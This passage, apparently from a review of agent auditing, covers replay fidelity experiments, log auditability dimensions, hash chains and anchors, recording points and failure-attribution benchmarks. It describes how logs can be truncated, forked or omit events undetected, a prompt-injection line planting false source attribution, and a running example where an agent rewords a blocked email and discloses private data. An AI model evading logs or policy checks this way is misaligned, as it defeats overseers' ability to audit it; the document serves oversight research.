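Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, examined how much the success of a replay depends on what researchers compare. They used AppWorld, a test environment with its own versions of apps such as Spotify, Gmail and Venmo, where the agent acts by writing short programs that call the apps. They replayed all 71 failures from an archive of 147 older runs by a GPT-4o model from 2024.

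Each replay started a fresh copy of AppWorld and executed the recorded programs unchanged, without calling a model. The apps ran again, whereas ActiveGraph uses stored tool results. The experiment therefore tested whether the same actions would lead to the same results in a rebuilt environment.

Liu and Lu used two configurations. The first followed the declared settings of the original runs, including a seed of 123 for the random generator. The second also reset the generator to that seed before every step. With two repetitions of each configuration, they made 284 attempts.

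A run passed only if both repetitions of its replay matched the original on the printed output, 12 files recording changes to the apps' databases, and the result from AppWorld's automatic checker. Under the declared settings, 42 of the 71 runs passed (59%). With the generator reset before each step, 68 passed (96%).

Using the same seed wasn't enough to reproduce a run, because two runs also have to be at the same position in the series of random draws when they reach a given step. This matters at login in AppWorld, which draws each login token's expiry time at random. All 41 runs with at most one login request passed both under the declared settings and when the generator was reset. Of the 30 runs with more login requests, only one passed under the declared settings, while 27 passed when the generator was reset. Runs with repeated logins also tended to be longer and to use more apps, so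 the logins may not explain the whole difference.

Resetting the random number generator reproduced the archived runs better, but this doesn't prove that the original software reset it too. Liu and Lu present the reset as an experimental change because they don't know exactly how the original program handled random numbers.

### When a mismatch matters

Under the declared settings, 29 replays failed the full comparison, but most of them had reached the same end state as the original run. In 25 of the 29, the first mismatch was in the printed text about a token's expiry. Liu and Lu let the rest of the recorded programs run anyway, and 24 of the 25 ended with the same database changes and the same checker result. The other was too slow to finish, even with ten minutes per attempt.

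| What had to match | Accepted, declared settings | Accepted, generator reset before each step | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and checker's result | 42 | 68 | 26 |
| Database changes and checker's result | 66 | 70 | 4 |
| Checker's result only | 70 | 70 | 0 |

The unfinished run counts as unknown in the last two rows, so 70 is the highest possible number there.

The remaining gap of four reflects real differences in the data. Database files can differ even when their final contents are the same, for example if they list the changes in another order, so Liu and Lu compared the contents directly. In all four runs, rows in the phone app's tables differed between the two settings. The affected tables included those for users and text messages, and the stored password-reset codes also differed.

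The checker's result matched in these four runs because the checker tests only what the task requires. A matching result is also weak evidence of an accurate replay here, since all 71 original runs failed and an agent can fail the same task in many ways. Comparing printed text is too strict, because it rejects replays over details that don't affect the outcome. Even with the generator reset, two replays failed this comparison only because Python had formatted an error message differently.

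Ignoring differences in the text would still be unsafe when a live model takes over from the replay. The recorded programs can't react to a different expiry time, but a model might, for example by logging in again. Whether a mismatch matters therefore depends on the purpose of the replay. Someone who only wants to know what ended up in the database can tolerate more mismatches than someone who wants to continue the run.

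The timing of a comparison can also create false mismatches. When Liu and Lu exported the databases after running the checker instead of before, accepted runs fell from 42 to 35 under the declared settings and from 68 to 58 with the reset. The replayed data was intact, but the checker had redirected the export to another database. Exporting from the original source fixed all ten affected runs in the reset group.

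The percentages come from one old version of AppWorld and one family of models, so they don't indicate how often replays of current agents would succeed. Liu and Lu also replayed 12 runs from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a separate test of tool use, and found no discrepancies. Most of the calls in those runs were simple file operations, where hidden differences are less likely.

### Hidden state

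One AppWorld run, with 65 steps and 20 logins, passed every check under both settings. Both versions produced the same printed output, database contents and checker's result. But their random generators stopped at different positions, which none of the checks covered, so the resulting systems were different.

Liu and Lu then added one more call to both versions, asking Spotify to send a password-reset code to a particular email address. Both versions returned the same success message but wrote different rows to the Spotify and Gmail databases, including different reset codes. Comparing only the request and the reply would not have revealed this difference, which appeared in both repetitions. It disappeared when Liu and Lu set the two generators to the same value just before the call.

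Neither reset code is better, so this difference is harmless. A second experiment on the same run had a more serious effect. The 20 logins produced 20 different tokens under the declared settings, but they all produced the same token when the generator was reset before each step. The run printed only the first token, so the output looked identical in both cases.

Liu and Lu added a short program that logged out with the current token and then used the first token to read and change a playlist. Under the declared settings, the first token still worked, and the program added an entry to the playlist. With the reset, the logout had canceled the only token, so AppWorld refused both requests. AppWorld keeps its list of canceled tokens in memory, so comparing databases can't reveal it.

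To check this explanation, Liu and Lu made the tokens the same in both versions, and AppWorld refused the requests in both. When they made the tokens different, AppWorld accepted the requests in both, although one of the two repetitions of this test failed for technical reasons.

These two demonstrations show that a replay can pass reasonable checks and still be the wrong starting point for further tests. They were deliberately chosen and both use the same run, so they don't show how common hidden state is. Comparing the full content of every request, as Luan and colleagues require, might have caught the token problem, because the two versions had already sent different tokens in earlier calls, but Liu and Lu didn't test this.

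Suppose the company rebuilds the state just before the office agent wrote the email and tries different instructions from there. Any difference in the result could come from something missing in the rebuilt state, such as a login that has since expired, rather than from the new instructions. An investigator who only reads the record of the run doesn't have this problem.

### Running a different model over old tool results

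Companies often replace their models, and a recording of past work looks like an easy way to test the new one. In *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, Vispute and Kadam (2026) propose giving a new model the tool results that an old one received and comparing their conclusions. Their example is an agent at Oracle that investigates database failures. The agent found that a connection service on one of three servers was down, looked further, and concluded that the server had run out of memory. In the replay, a newer model would receive the same results without touching the live database.

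Vispute and Kadam planned to test this on 50 past incidents but have not reported results. The proposal works only while the new model makes the same requests as the old one. If the new model queried the servers' memory and the old agent had never done so, the recording would contain no response to that query.

In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) measured how soon this happens. Two open models, Qwen3-4B and the larger Qwen3-14B, worked on software problems at temperature zero. At 30% or 70% of the way through a run, Gonuguntla rebuilt the environment in a fresh container by repeating the recorded commands, then let the other model continue. As a control, the original model continued from the same point. The rebuilding was reliable, with 99.99% of 11,702 repeated commands finishing with the same return code as before.

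When the other model took over early, its first command differed from the recorded one in 74% to 77% of cases, compared with 6% to 35% for the same model. The next table gives the average share of the remaining recorded steps that came before the first difference, which is roughly how much of the recording would still have been usable.

| Original model | Point of takeover | Usable if the other model continues | Usable if the same model continues |
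|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 30% | 3% | 27% |
| Qwen3-4B | 70% | 34% | 63% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 8% | 74% |
| Qwen3-14B | 70% | 39% | 86% |

Gonuguntla compared the exact text of commands, so two commands that do the same thing in different words count as different. This exaggerates how much the models' behavior changed. But a lookup by hash also requires an exact match, so the figures are a fair guide to how soon stored responses would run out.

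In the control runs, Qwen3-4B departed from its own recording in more than 90% of cases, and Qwen3-14B did so in about half. The two models ran with differently compressed weights, so the difference in rates may come from the serving software as well as from the models.

Gonuguntla also tested a shortcut that avoids live runs. It predicts the result of switching models by looking up whether the new model solved the same problem in its own earlier recording. The predictions were right in 97% to 100% of cases only because the agents failed almost every problem. In the five cases where either the prediction or the actual result was a success, the prediction was always wrong, missing three successes and predicting two that didn't happen. Always predicting failure would have been right in two of those five cases.

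Five cases are too few to estimate an error rate, and the models solved at most 3% of the problems in their original runs. Stronger models might follow each other's paths more closely, though the repeated-run experiments give little reason to expect it. The measurements of when commands diverge are more convincing because they come from about 700 comparisons and don't depend on whether the agent succeeded.

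A strict replay stops when the stored responses run out. The alternative is to continue live in a rebuilt environment, as Gonuguntla did. This is practical for a coding agent whose whole environment fits in a container. It is much harder for the office agent, because the company can't restore an outside service to its state on the day of the email.

Continuing live also brings back the model's random variation, so a single continuation proves little. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) proposes that researchers measure a replay's fidelity before they interpret the continuation. They could fix the random draws and check that an unedited replay agrees with the original. If they can't fix the draws, as may be the case with hosted models, they could run the agent many times from both the live and the restored state and check that the results agree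 within a preset margin. For the office agent, they might compare how often it discloses private data.

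## Studies of log design: which questions a record can settle

Replays and audits can use only what was recorded. Whoever designs an agent's log therefore decides, before anyone complains, which questions an investigator will be able to answer. The main choices are what each entry contains, who writes it, and how to protect it against later changes.

### Five conditions for an audit

Nian and colleagues derive their five dimensions of auditability from the verdict an auditor has to reach. To reach a complete verdict on the office agent, an auditor would have to establish which email it sent, in what circumstances, whether sending it broke a rule, who was responsible, and how far the evidence can be trusted. Each finding depends on a different property of the log.

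| Dimension | The auditor's question | How to measure it | A failure in the email case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions in the log, and share of the necessary fields in each entry | The log shows a database lookup but not which customer it concerned |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of the run's phases that appear, and amount of activity missing | The log omits the blocked first draft |
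| Policy checkability | Did the action follow the rules? | Share of rules that the log can decide, and delay before a violation becomes detectable | The log has no field for approvals |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete chain back to the person who started them | The log names the email tool but not the employee |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Four levels: unprotected, append-only, hash-chained, signed | The operator can edit the log unnoticed |

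Most dimensions need more than one measure. A log that lists every tool call but no arguments covers all the actions, yet an auditor couldn't reconstruct any of them. A log might also show nine of a run's ten phases, but the missing phase could be one step long or a thousand.

Each company has to choose its own thresholds, and Nian and colleagues give no guidance on how high to set them. Two companies could both call their agents auditable while keeping very different logs.

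### Why a longer log can't replace a missing field

Proposition 1 in *Auditable Agents* states that a log can't show whether a rule was followed if it lacks a field that the rule depends on. Suppose a company's rule is that the agent may send an email only after an employee approves it. The log records every tool call, with its arguments and the time, but not approvals, so it can't show whether the agent followed the rule.

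Two different histories could have produced this log. In one, an employee read the draft and approved it at 10:02, and the agent sent it at 10:03. In the other, nobody looked at the draft, and the agent still sent it at 10:03. Any method that uses the log to choose between these histories will make the same choice in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. The log therefore can't show which history happened. Adding more entries of the same kind wouldn't help, because they would also be the same in both histories.

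Nian and colleagues' proof is shorter because they define a rule as decidable only if the entries together contain every field it needs, so a rule with a missing field is undecidable by definition. Yue Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove related results in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* by comparing two histories, and the comparison shows why the definition is reasonable.

Unlike a missing approval field, an empty one is good evidence that nobody approved the email, if the software reliably records every approval.

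Existing logs often omit information that an audit needs. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study that checked recorded agent runs against rules about the order of events. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. The checker caught most attacks but flagged 29.3% of harmless runs.

Standards can have the same gap. In September 2026, a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, published a draft on identity management for agents. According to Yue Zhao and colleagues, the draft's seven minimum audit fields include the action the agent requested but not arguments such as an email's recipient. A log with only those fields couldn't show whether the agent had emailed anyone outside the company.

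Proposition 1 covers only structural rules, which a program can check from recorded fields. The rule in the complaint forbids the agent from disclosing private data, and whether the agent broke it depends on what the email means. Even if the log contains the full text, someone has to read it and judge. The company could add a structural rule that serves a similar purpose, such as requiring approval for any outside email that the agent writes after opening a customer's file.

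### From one email to every email

Companies usually make claims about all of an agent's actions, such as that a person approves every external email. Yue Zhao and colleagues, some of whom also wrote *Auditable Agents*, propose setting four things before anyone examines the evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and period the claim covers, the records needed to settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict.

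In their constructed example, every external email with an attachment needs a permission that a person approved beforehand, naming the recipient and the attachment. There are three records: the agent's own log, the log of the server that issues permissions, and the log of the mail gateway, which every external email must pass through. They show four kinds of case:

- All three records agree on an email, and the server shows an earlier approval. This email followed the policy.
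- The agent's log shows that a user confirmed an email in the chat window, but the server's complete log has no permission for it. This email violated the policy.
- No surviving record shows a permission, but the server's log for that hour is lost. Nobody can tell whether the email followed the policy.
- The gateway shows an email that is missing from the agent's signed log. This case is also undecidable, because a person may have used the agent's account.

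The email with only a chat confirmation is enough to refute the claim. To support the claim, the company would have to match every delivery to a permission and show that no email could have bypassed the gateway.

An approval record, such as the chat confirmation, has to identify the exact text approved. If the entry for the office agent's email contains only "approved", an auditor can't tell whether the employee saw the blocked draft or the reworded one. Even a record that identifies the exact text can't establish whether the employee read it carefully.

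Yue Zhao and colleagues wrote these records as teaching examples, without running an agent. The records make the logic clear but don't indicate how many real claims a company could support.

### Hash chains, signatures and outside anchors

A hash chain makes later changes visible by computing each entry's hash from the entry itself and the hash before it: hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ). Here H is the hash function, eᵢ is the entry, and h₀ is a fixed starting value. A log of the office agent's run might contain three entries:

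| Entry | Content | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|
| e₁ | 10:01: the agent opens the customer's file | h₁ = H(h₀, e₁) |
| e₂ | 10:02: a policy check blocks the email | h₂ = H(h₁, e₂) |
| e₃ | 10:04: the agent sends a reworded email | h₃ = H(h₂, e₃) |

If someone changes "blocks" to "allows" in e₂, an auditor who recomputes the hash gets a value that doesn't match h₂. If the editor also replaces h₂, the mismatch moves to h₃, which depends on the old h₂. To hide the change, the editor must recompute every later hash, which a computer can do quickly even for a long log. The chain then looks valid, and only someone who kept a copy of the original h₃ can tell that the log was changed.

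A digital signature makes it harder to rewrite a log undetected. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. An intruder who gets into the log without the key can't sign a rewritten version. The operator usually has the key, however, so a signature offers little protection against an operator with a motive to edit the log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) similarly notes that the auditor must still trust the operator when an append-only log is kept in the operator's own systems.

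An outside anchor, a copy of the latest hash kept beyond the operator's control, can reveal that a log has been rewritten. *aiAuthZ* (2026) presents a system for authorizing agents' actions that lets operators export this hash to a public log or to storage that prevents overwriting. Without such a copy, the system's own checks would not detect that a privileged user had rewritten the whole log.

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested how much each layer of protection adds. They created a log of 10,000 synthetic events and tampered with it at ten positions. The hash chain alone revealed every reordering and nine of ten edits and deletions. It missed changes to the final event because no later hash depended on that event.

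To protect the final event, the recorder also groups every 100 events into a Merkle tree. It hashes the events in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one value, the root, represents the whole batch. With this addition, the test revealed all the edits and deletions. An auditor can also confirm that a single event belongs to a batch using about seven other hashes, without seeing the other 99 events. But the auditor needs a genuine copy of the root, which someone with full control of the machine could replace along with the log.

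An operator could also keep two versions of a log and show one to the customer and the other to a regulator. Each version is valid by itself, so neither the chain nor the tree detected any of the ten such forks in the test. Comparing the versions with externally stored roots detected all ten.

Bindschaedler and colleagues publish the roots on a blockchain. They estimate that 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $2.30 on a cheap network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. They measured the computing work on a test network and assumed the fees. With a blockchain, two companies in a dispute don't need to have agreed beforehand on whom to trust. For internal audits, Bindschaedler and colleagues consider write-once storage sufficient, and a timestamping service may be cheaper if both sides accept it. The company with the office agent could probably just send the latest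 hash to an outside auditor every hour.

### What a valid chain can miss

If someone cuts off the end of a log, the remaining entries still form a valid chain. Removing e₃ from the example would leave no trace that the agent sent the email. An outside copy of h₃ would reveal the loss, but a copy of h₂ would not, so someone could remove entries written since the last anchor without being detected. If an agent produces one event per second and anchors every 100 events, up to 100 seconds of entries could be lost this way.

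A hash chain also can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. If the harness skips the blocked draft, it computes a valid chain over the remaining entries. Dai and colleagues tested this in *Hearsay*, a 2026 preprint, by introducing 28 omissions and false entries into a harness's record of its own activity. A hash chain over that record revealed none of them, while a separate log kept outside the harness revealed them all.

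False entries can be honest mistakes. A hash chain would have preserved NovaFabric's false count of stored tool results and the wrong temperature settings in Khatchadourian's logs. Signing the logs later wouldn't have helped either, since a late signature can show only that nobody changed the log after it was signed.

An attacker can also try to plant false information in a log through the text an agent reads, for example by adding a line to a web page that attributes the text to a trusted source. In a test that Shah and Kathrotia cite, one such line defeated a simple source check in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. The harness can prevent this by labeling each text according to the tool call that returned it and ignoring any statement in the text about its own origin.

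### Where to record an action

The best protection against omissions is a second record made at a different recording point, because each point covers a different part of the office agent's run.

| Recording point | What it can capture | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account | The actions that the model lists and the reasons it gives | Anything that the model leaves out or misstates |
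| The harness | The input it assembles, tool calls, results, retries, and approvals that pass through it | Actions that bypass it, and changes on the model provider's server |
| The tool's side, such as a mail gateway | The actual recipient, attachments and time of delivery | Blocked drafts, the customer lookup, and sometimes who used the account |
| The operating system | Programs started, files opened and network connections made | The purpose of an action, approvals, and usually the content of encrypted messages |

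Shah and Kathrotia have the harness write the log entries, because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted. This protects the log from the agent but not from the operator, who controls the harness. A gateway run by another team or company is a more independent recorder, but it records only what passes through it.

For the office agent, it would work well to combine logs from the harness and the mail gateway. The harness log would show that the customer's data entered the model's input and that a policy check blocked the first draft. The gateway log would confirm which email left the company. Each email needs the same identifier in both logs, or an auditor may be unable to match the entries.

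Operating system records are more useful for coding agents, which can write and run their own programs, than for office agents. The harness log might show only that a coding agent started a script, while the operating system could show that the script opened a customer database. If an office agent uses an online email service, the operating system would show little more than an encrypted connection.

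Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the software that records tool calls on hardware that can prove to outsiders which code it is running. An auditor could then check that the operator hadn't replaced or disabled the recorder. They haven't built this, and an agent with another way to send email could still avoid the recorder.

### What existing schemas record

A schema determines which fields each log entry contains. OpenTelemetry represents a run as a series of spans, each covering one operation. A model call's span is named after the type of operation and the model. By default, OpenTelemetry leaves out the content of messages and tool calls.

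Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, existing tools should keep using the older version of the conventions by default until a user selects the new one. Two companies that both use OpenTelemetry could therefore have logs with different fields.

TRACE, an open-source package for controlled experiments on agents, keeps a much more detailed log (Hagar, 2026, *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*). It records the complete input that the harness assembles before each model call, the exact request sent to the provider, every tool definition and tool call, and every change to the agent's files. It also records both the model name the researcher requested and the one the provider reports.

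TRACE also records how the harness uses memories, which are notes about a user that carry over between conversations. The log shows which memories the harness selected, how it worded them, where it inserted them and whether they changed.

An experiment with TRACE shows why these fields matter. Hagar asked six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. For each question, every model got the same ten search results. In some trials, the harness also inserted a one-sentence memory saying that the user liked to read a particular publisher. The memory made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three sources cited.

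The memory was in a hidden message, so a log of the visible conversation would have contained the same question and search results whether or not the memory was there. An investigator with only that log might have concluded that the model simply preferred the publisher.

Shah and Kathrotia designed their schema for audits. The harness writes an entry whenever information moves between parts of the system, for example when it adds a tool result to the model's input, shortens that input, saves a memory or carries out an action. Entries include the source of each text and the identifier of any approval, along with how many times the agent has used that approval. The three schemas differ in what they would reveal about the email:

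| Question | OpenTelemetry's defaults | TRACE | Shah and Kathrotia's schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| What input did the harness assemble? | Not recorded | Full text | Hashes that point to stored text |
| Which customer's file did the agent open? | Not recorded | Recorded | Recorded |
| Did the harness drop an instruction when it shortened the input? | Not recorded | An investigator can compare successive inputs | Listed as kept or dropped |
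| Did an employee approve the email? | Not recorded | Not among the logged fields | Recorded, with the number of uses |

To test the schema, Shah and Kathrotia created 120 harmless runs and 120 with a deliberate fault, such as a lost instruction or a reused approval. Checks based on OpenTelemetry-style spans found 28 of the faults and wrongly flagged 42 harmless runs. A log of tool calls alone revealed 20 faults and the full schema revealed 118, both with no false alarms.

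The most useful fields linked each text to the texts it came from. The software traced 98.3% of the faults to the right step with the full schema and 48.3% without those links.

Shah and Kathrotia chose both the faults and the fields, so a high score was likely. The test confirms that the fields contain the information needed to detect those six types of fault, but a deployed agent might fail in ways that the schema doesn't cover.

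Named fields also make a long log easier to search. When Bindschaedler and colleagues looked for one policy check in a synthetic incident, a text search of plain logs returned 79 matches, only one of which was correct. A search by field returned only the correct entry. They compared their system with very basic logs, so a mature monitoring product would probably do better than the text search.

### How much logging slows an agent down

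Signed records add little delay. Nian and colleagues report results for their own program, Aegis, which intercepts each tool call, checks it against a policy, allows it, blocks it or refers it to a human, and writes signed, hash-chained records. In 1,000 consecutive tool calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls took no more than 23.1 milliseconds. A model call typically takes between one and 30 seconds, so users wouldn't notice the delay. A run with 300 tool calls would take about 2.5 seconds longer.

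The 8.3 milliseconds cover extracting the text, a network round trip, classifying the call and evaluating the policy. The figure may not include signing, which Nian and colleagues don't list. Signing probably adds little time, because other measurements suggest that writing protected records is fast. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured a median of about 48 microseconds per event for their full system, compared with 20 for plain logging. About one event in 100 took around 30 milliseconds because the software was preparing a blockchain transaction, which it could do in the background.

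Needless interruptions may be a bigger problem than delay. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a test set but also wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, a run with 300 harmless calls would have three or four false alarms. If each one needed a human decision, employees might start approving calls without reading them, and the approval records would be weaker evidence that anyone had reviewed them.

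### What surveys show about current practice

To support their claim that current agents are hard to audit, Nian and colleagues ran a security scan of six open-source projects, including the coding agents OpenHands and SWE-agent. Their scanner reported 617 findings, of which it rated 269 as critical. About 64% involved tools that accept input from the model without checking it.

The scan is only indirect evidence about auditability because it checked code for security flaws and didn't examine logs from actual runs. A project could have an unsafe email tool and an excellent log of every email it sent, or a safe tool and no log at all. Nian and colleagues argue, plausibly, that a system without basic security is unlikely to produce trustworthy records, but the scan doesn't test this.

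The number of findings is also uncertain, since only 134 of the 617 were in the scanner's highest-confidence category. In a separate scan of the AI assistant OpenClaw, an automatic review classified 615 of 680 initial findings as likely false alarms.

Nian and colleagues' review of earlier research is more direct evidence. None of the approaches they compared covered all five dimensions, and only two protected their records against undetected changes. They rated what each paper specifies, so the review doesn't show what companies do in practice.

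Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, looked at 30 widely used agent products, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio. They collected 45 pieces of information about each product as of the end of 2025, including its approval requirements and monitoring. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries. Only four products had published safety evaluations of the agent itself.

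The index relies on public documents and correspondence, and only four developers sent substantive comments, so a company with a thorough private log could look the same as one with none. In either case, the company has not given customers choosing an agent a way to find out before an incident what evidence would be available.

### Recovering authorship without a log

Sometimes only the agents' output survives, for example because someone copied it into a report without its metadata. Nian and colleagues describe a method, implicit execution tracing, for estimating which agent wrote each passage of such output. While each agent writes, the software slightly shifts the probabilities of its tokens in a pattern determined by a secret key. An auditor with the keys can later look for these patterns in the text.

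In tests with four to six agents working together, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. When the researchers removed all agent identifiers, they reported agent-level attribution of only about 21% to 24%, compared with 0% to 4% for other methods. Random guessing among four to six agents would be right 17% to 25% of the time, well above the other methods' scores. The agent-level figures therefore probably use a stricter measure, and the two sets of results may not be directly comparable.

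The method also requires the operator to add the patterns while the agents are writing, which is possible only with control over how the model chooses its tokens. Customers of hosted models normally don't have this control.

Even if attribution were perfect, it could show which of several agents wrote the sentence with the private data in the email, but not which file the data came from or whether an employee approved the message. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't check compliance with policies or repair an altered record.

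### Storage, personal data and erasure

Protected entries are small if they contain only identifiers and hashes. At about 500 bytes per entry, a run with 1,000 entries takes half a megabyte. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that a million such runs per day would produce half a terabyte of entries daily, not counting the stored texts that the hashes point to. Records of agents that operate a computer through its screen need far more space, because 1,000 screenshots can take hundreds of megabytes or several gigabytes.

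A log that stores full text can also grow quickly, because the harness sends the earlier conversation again at every step. If each of 200 steps adds two kilobytes, the final input is 400 kilobytes, but saving the complete input at every step takes about 40 megabytes. A log can avoid most of this repetition by storing each piece of text once and using hashes to record which pieces the model received at each step.

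Personal data is a harder problem than storage. An older edition of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations* requires any tool that records prompts to let users turn the recording off, partly for privacy. But a company that turns it off can't later establish what the office agent disclosed.

Encryption offers a compromise. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' system, the permanent chain contains hashes and basic details such as the tool's name and the time. The system stores the full content separately and encrypts each event with a different key. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can receive the keys to those three and read nothing else.

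Separate storage also helps when a customer asks the company to delete her data, which the GDPR entitles her to do in many cases. Deleting an entry would break an ordinary hash chain. *aiAuthZ* instead clears the encrypted content, keeps its hash, and adds an entry recording the deletion. The chain remains valid because its hashes don't depend on the encrypted copy.

Destroying an encryption key can have the same effect as deleting the content, but only if nobody can recreate the key. Bindschaedler and colleagues derive each event's key from a batch key, so destroying one event's key does not make that event unreadable while the batch key exists. Destroying the batch key makes every other event in the batch unreadable too, unless the operator first protects those events with new keys. The operator would also have to replace the master key, because the batch keys are derived from it.

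The remaining hashes can still reveal information. If an entry contains an ordinary hash of a phone number, someone could hash every possible number until one matched. Shah and Kathrotia recommend hashes that also depend on a secret key, which prevents this guessing as long as the key stays secret. It is unsettled whether the result counts as erasure under the GDPR, and Bindschaedler and colleagues make no legal claim for their method.

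The company also has to decide how long to keep the content. The AI Act's six-month minimum for high-risk systems may be too short if the agent stores memories, because an email sent today could depend on a conversation from last year. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping the source of each memory for as long as the memory exists. The model provider may keep a copy of the requests, but it sets its own retention period, so the company can't assume the copy will still exist when a complaint arrives.

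Any deletion limits later investigations. After the company erases the content of the office agent's run, it can still use the remaining log to prove that the agent sent an email at 10:04 and that a policy check had blocked an earlier one. But if the recipient complains, the company can't find out from the log what the email disclosed.

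## Benchmarks on finding the cause of a failure from its trace

Someone with a full trace of the office agent's run still has to work out which step caused the disclosure. The private data appears in the email, but the mistake may have come earlier, for example when the agent opened a file it didn't need. Researchers call this failure attribution. They test models on it by giving them logs of failed runs and comparing their answers with the step that is known to be the cause or that experts chose.

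### How the benchmarks are built

Much of this work uses Who&When, a benchmark that Zhang, Yin and colleagues introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). It contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents with different roles, such as browsing the web or reading files. In 126 of the runs, an algorithm assembled the team for one particular question, and the logs have at most ten steps. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of five agents, and their logs have 5 to 130 steps.

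Each run's label identifies the responsible agent and the step where it made the decisive error. Let Z(τ) = 1 if run τ failed and 0 if it succeeded, and let τₖ be the same run with a correct action at step k and later steps adjusted accordingly. Step k is decisive if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τₖ) = 0. If several steps qualify, the label gives the earliest. Suppose the office agent opens the wrong file at step 2 and copies private data from it at step 5. Correcting either step would prevent the disclosure, so the label would give step 2.

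The corrected run τₖ is hypothetical. Three experts read the logs, visited the same websites as the agents where necessary, and judged what a correction would have changed. This took 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per run.

The main scores are the share of runs in which a method names the right agent and the share in which it names the exact step. Naming the agent is easier, because one agent may act many times in a run. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) tested GPT-4o on whole logs of Magentic-One runs without giving it the correct answers. The model named the right agent in 59.8% of cases but the right step in only 6.9%.

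TRAIL, which Deshpande and colleagues published in 2025, consists of traces in which people marked the errors and sorted them by type. Shah and Kathrotia report that models that can read very long texts performed poorly at locating these errors.

### The first results

Zhang and colleagues tried three methods of finding the mistaken step with GPT-4o. In the first, the model reads the whole log at once and labels one step as the mistake. In the second, it reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it labels a mistake. The third is a binary search, in which the model labels one half of the log as containing the mistake, then repeats this on that half until one step remains.

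Reading step by step worked best for finding the step, with an accuracy of 14.2%. This widely quoted figure is an average over both kinds of run, and over tests with and without the correct answer to the question the agents were working on. The separate results are more informative:

| Method | Algorithm-built teams, answer supplied | Algorithm-built teams, no answer | Magentic-One, answer supplied | Magentic-One, no answer |
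|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 12.5% | 13.5% | 5.3% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | 25.5% | 15.3% | 7.0% | 8.8% |
| Binary search | 24.0% | 16.6% | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| Random guess | 19.1% | 19.1% | 4.2% | 4.2% |

On the short logs, no method beat a random guess unless GPT-4o had the correct answer. On the longest Magentic-One logs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods scored close to zero.

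A developer who tests an agent on old questions usually has the correct answers, but a company whose agent has just given a customer bad advice may know only that something went wrong.

### The best results of 2026

Newer methods find the step much more often. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found it in 52.7% of all 184 runs with the model GLM-5.2. The method first has the model map which earlier results each step used. It then picks out suspicious steps, traces where each error came from and what it affected, and chooses among those steps.

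In one run, the agents had to count the films that two rankings had in common. One agent retrieved a ranking at step 12. At step 16, another agent compared it with the second ranking and overlooked *Demon Slayer*, and at step 19 the system answered five instead of six. The method followed the links from step 12 to 16 to 19, which allowed it to compare the retrieved table with the second agent's output, and it correctly identified step 16 as the source of the error.

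Better models explain only part of the improvement; the rest came from the mapping and tracing. GLM-5.2 scored 27.2% when it only read the log step by step, compared with roughly 13% to 20% for GPT-4o over the same mix of runs. The right step was among the candidates in 83.2% of runs, but in about three out of ten of all runs, the model chose another step even though the right one was listed. Accuracy also fell to 17.2% on logs of 33 to 130 steps, which are closer in length to the runs of many working agents.

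*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to recognize the decisive step from Qwen3.5-27B's internal activity while the model reads the log, instead of asking a model for a verdict. The table compares exact-step accuracy for several methods. All figures except DeFA's come from *ReCast*, which left out two of the runs.

| Method | Model | Algorithm-built teams | Magentic-One | All runs, weighted by number |
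|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeFA | GLM-5.2 | Not reported | Not reported | 52.7% |
| ReCast | Qwen3.5-27B | 45.4% | 33.3% | 41.6% |
| CHIEF, which builds a causal graph from the log | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 39.8% | 24.1% | 34.8% |
| AgenTracer | Qwen3-8B with extra training | 37.3% | 20.7% | 32.0% |
| Step by step | GPT-5.6 Luna | 32.0% | 19.0% | 27.8% |
| Random guess | None | 16.4% | 5.8% | 13.0% |

DeFA and ReCast both define their input as the task and the recorded run. This suggests that neither was given the correct answer, but Deng and colleagues don't say so explicitly.

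AgenTracer shows that a small model can compete with larger ones if it has enough training examples. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) reports that AgenTracer was trained on about 2,500 failed runs, each labeled with the step that caused the failure. AgenTracer's developers produced such runs by planting faults and by replaying failures with changed actions, so they didn't need experts to read every log.

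Rankings of these methods can change from one paper to another. *StepFinder* (2026), which uses a language model only to encode each step as numbers, reports clearly better results on Who&When than methods that ask a model to judge. In Jin and colleagues' tests, it scored 22.9% on the algorithm-built teams and 19.0% on Magentic-One, no better than GPT-5.6 Luna reading the trace step by step. Jin and colleagues have a competing method, as do most people who publish these comparisons.

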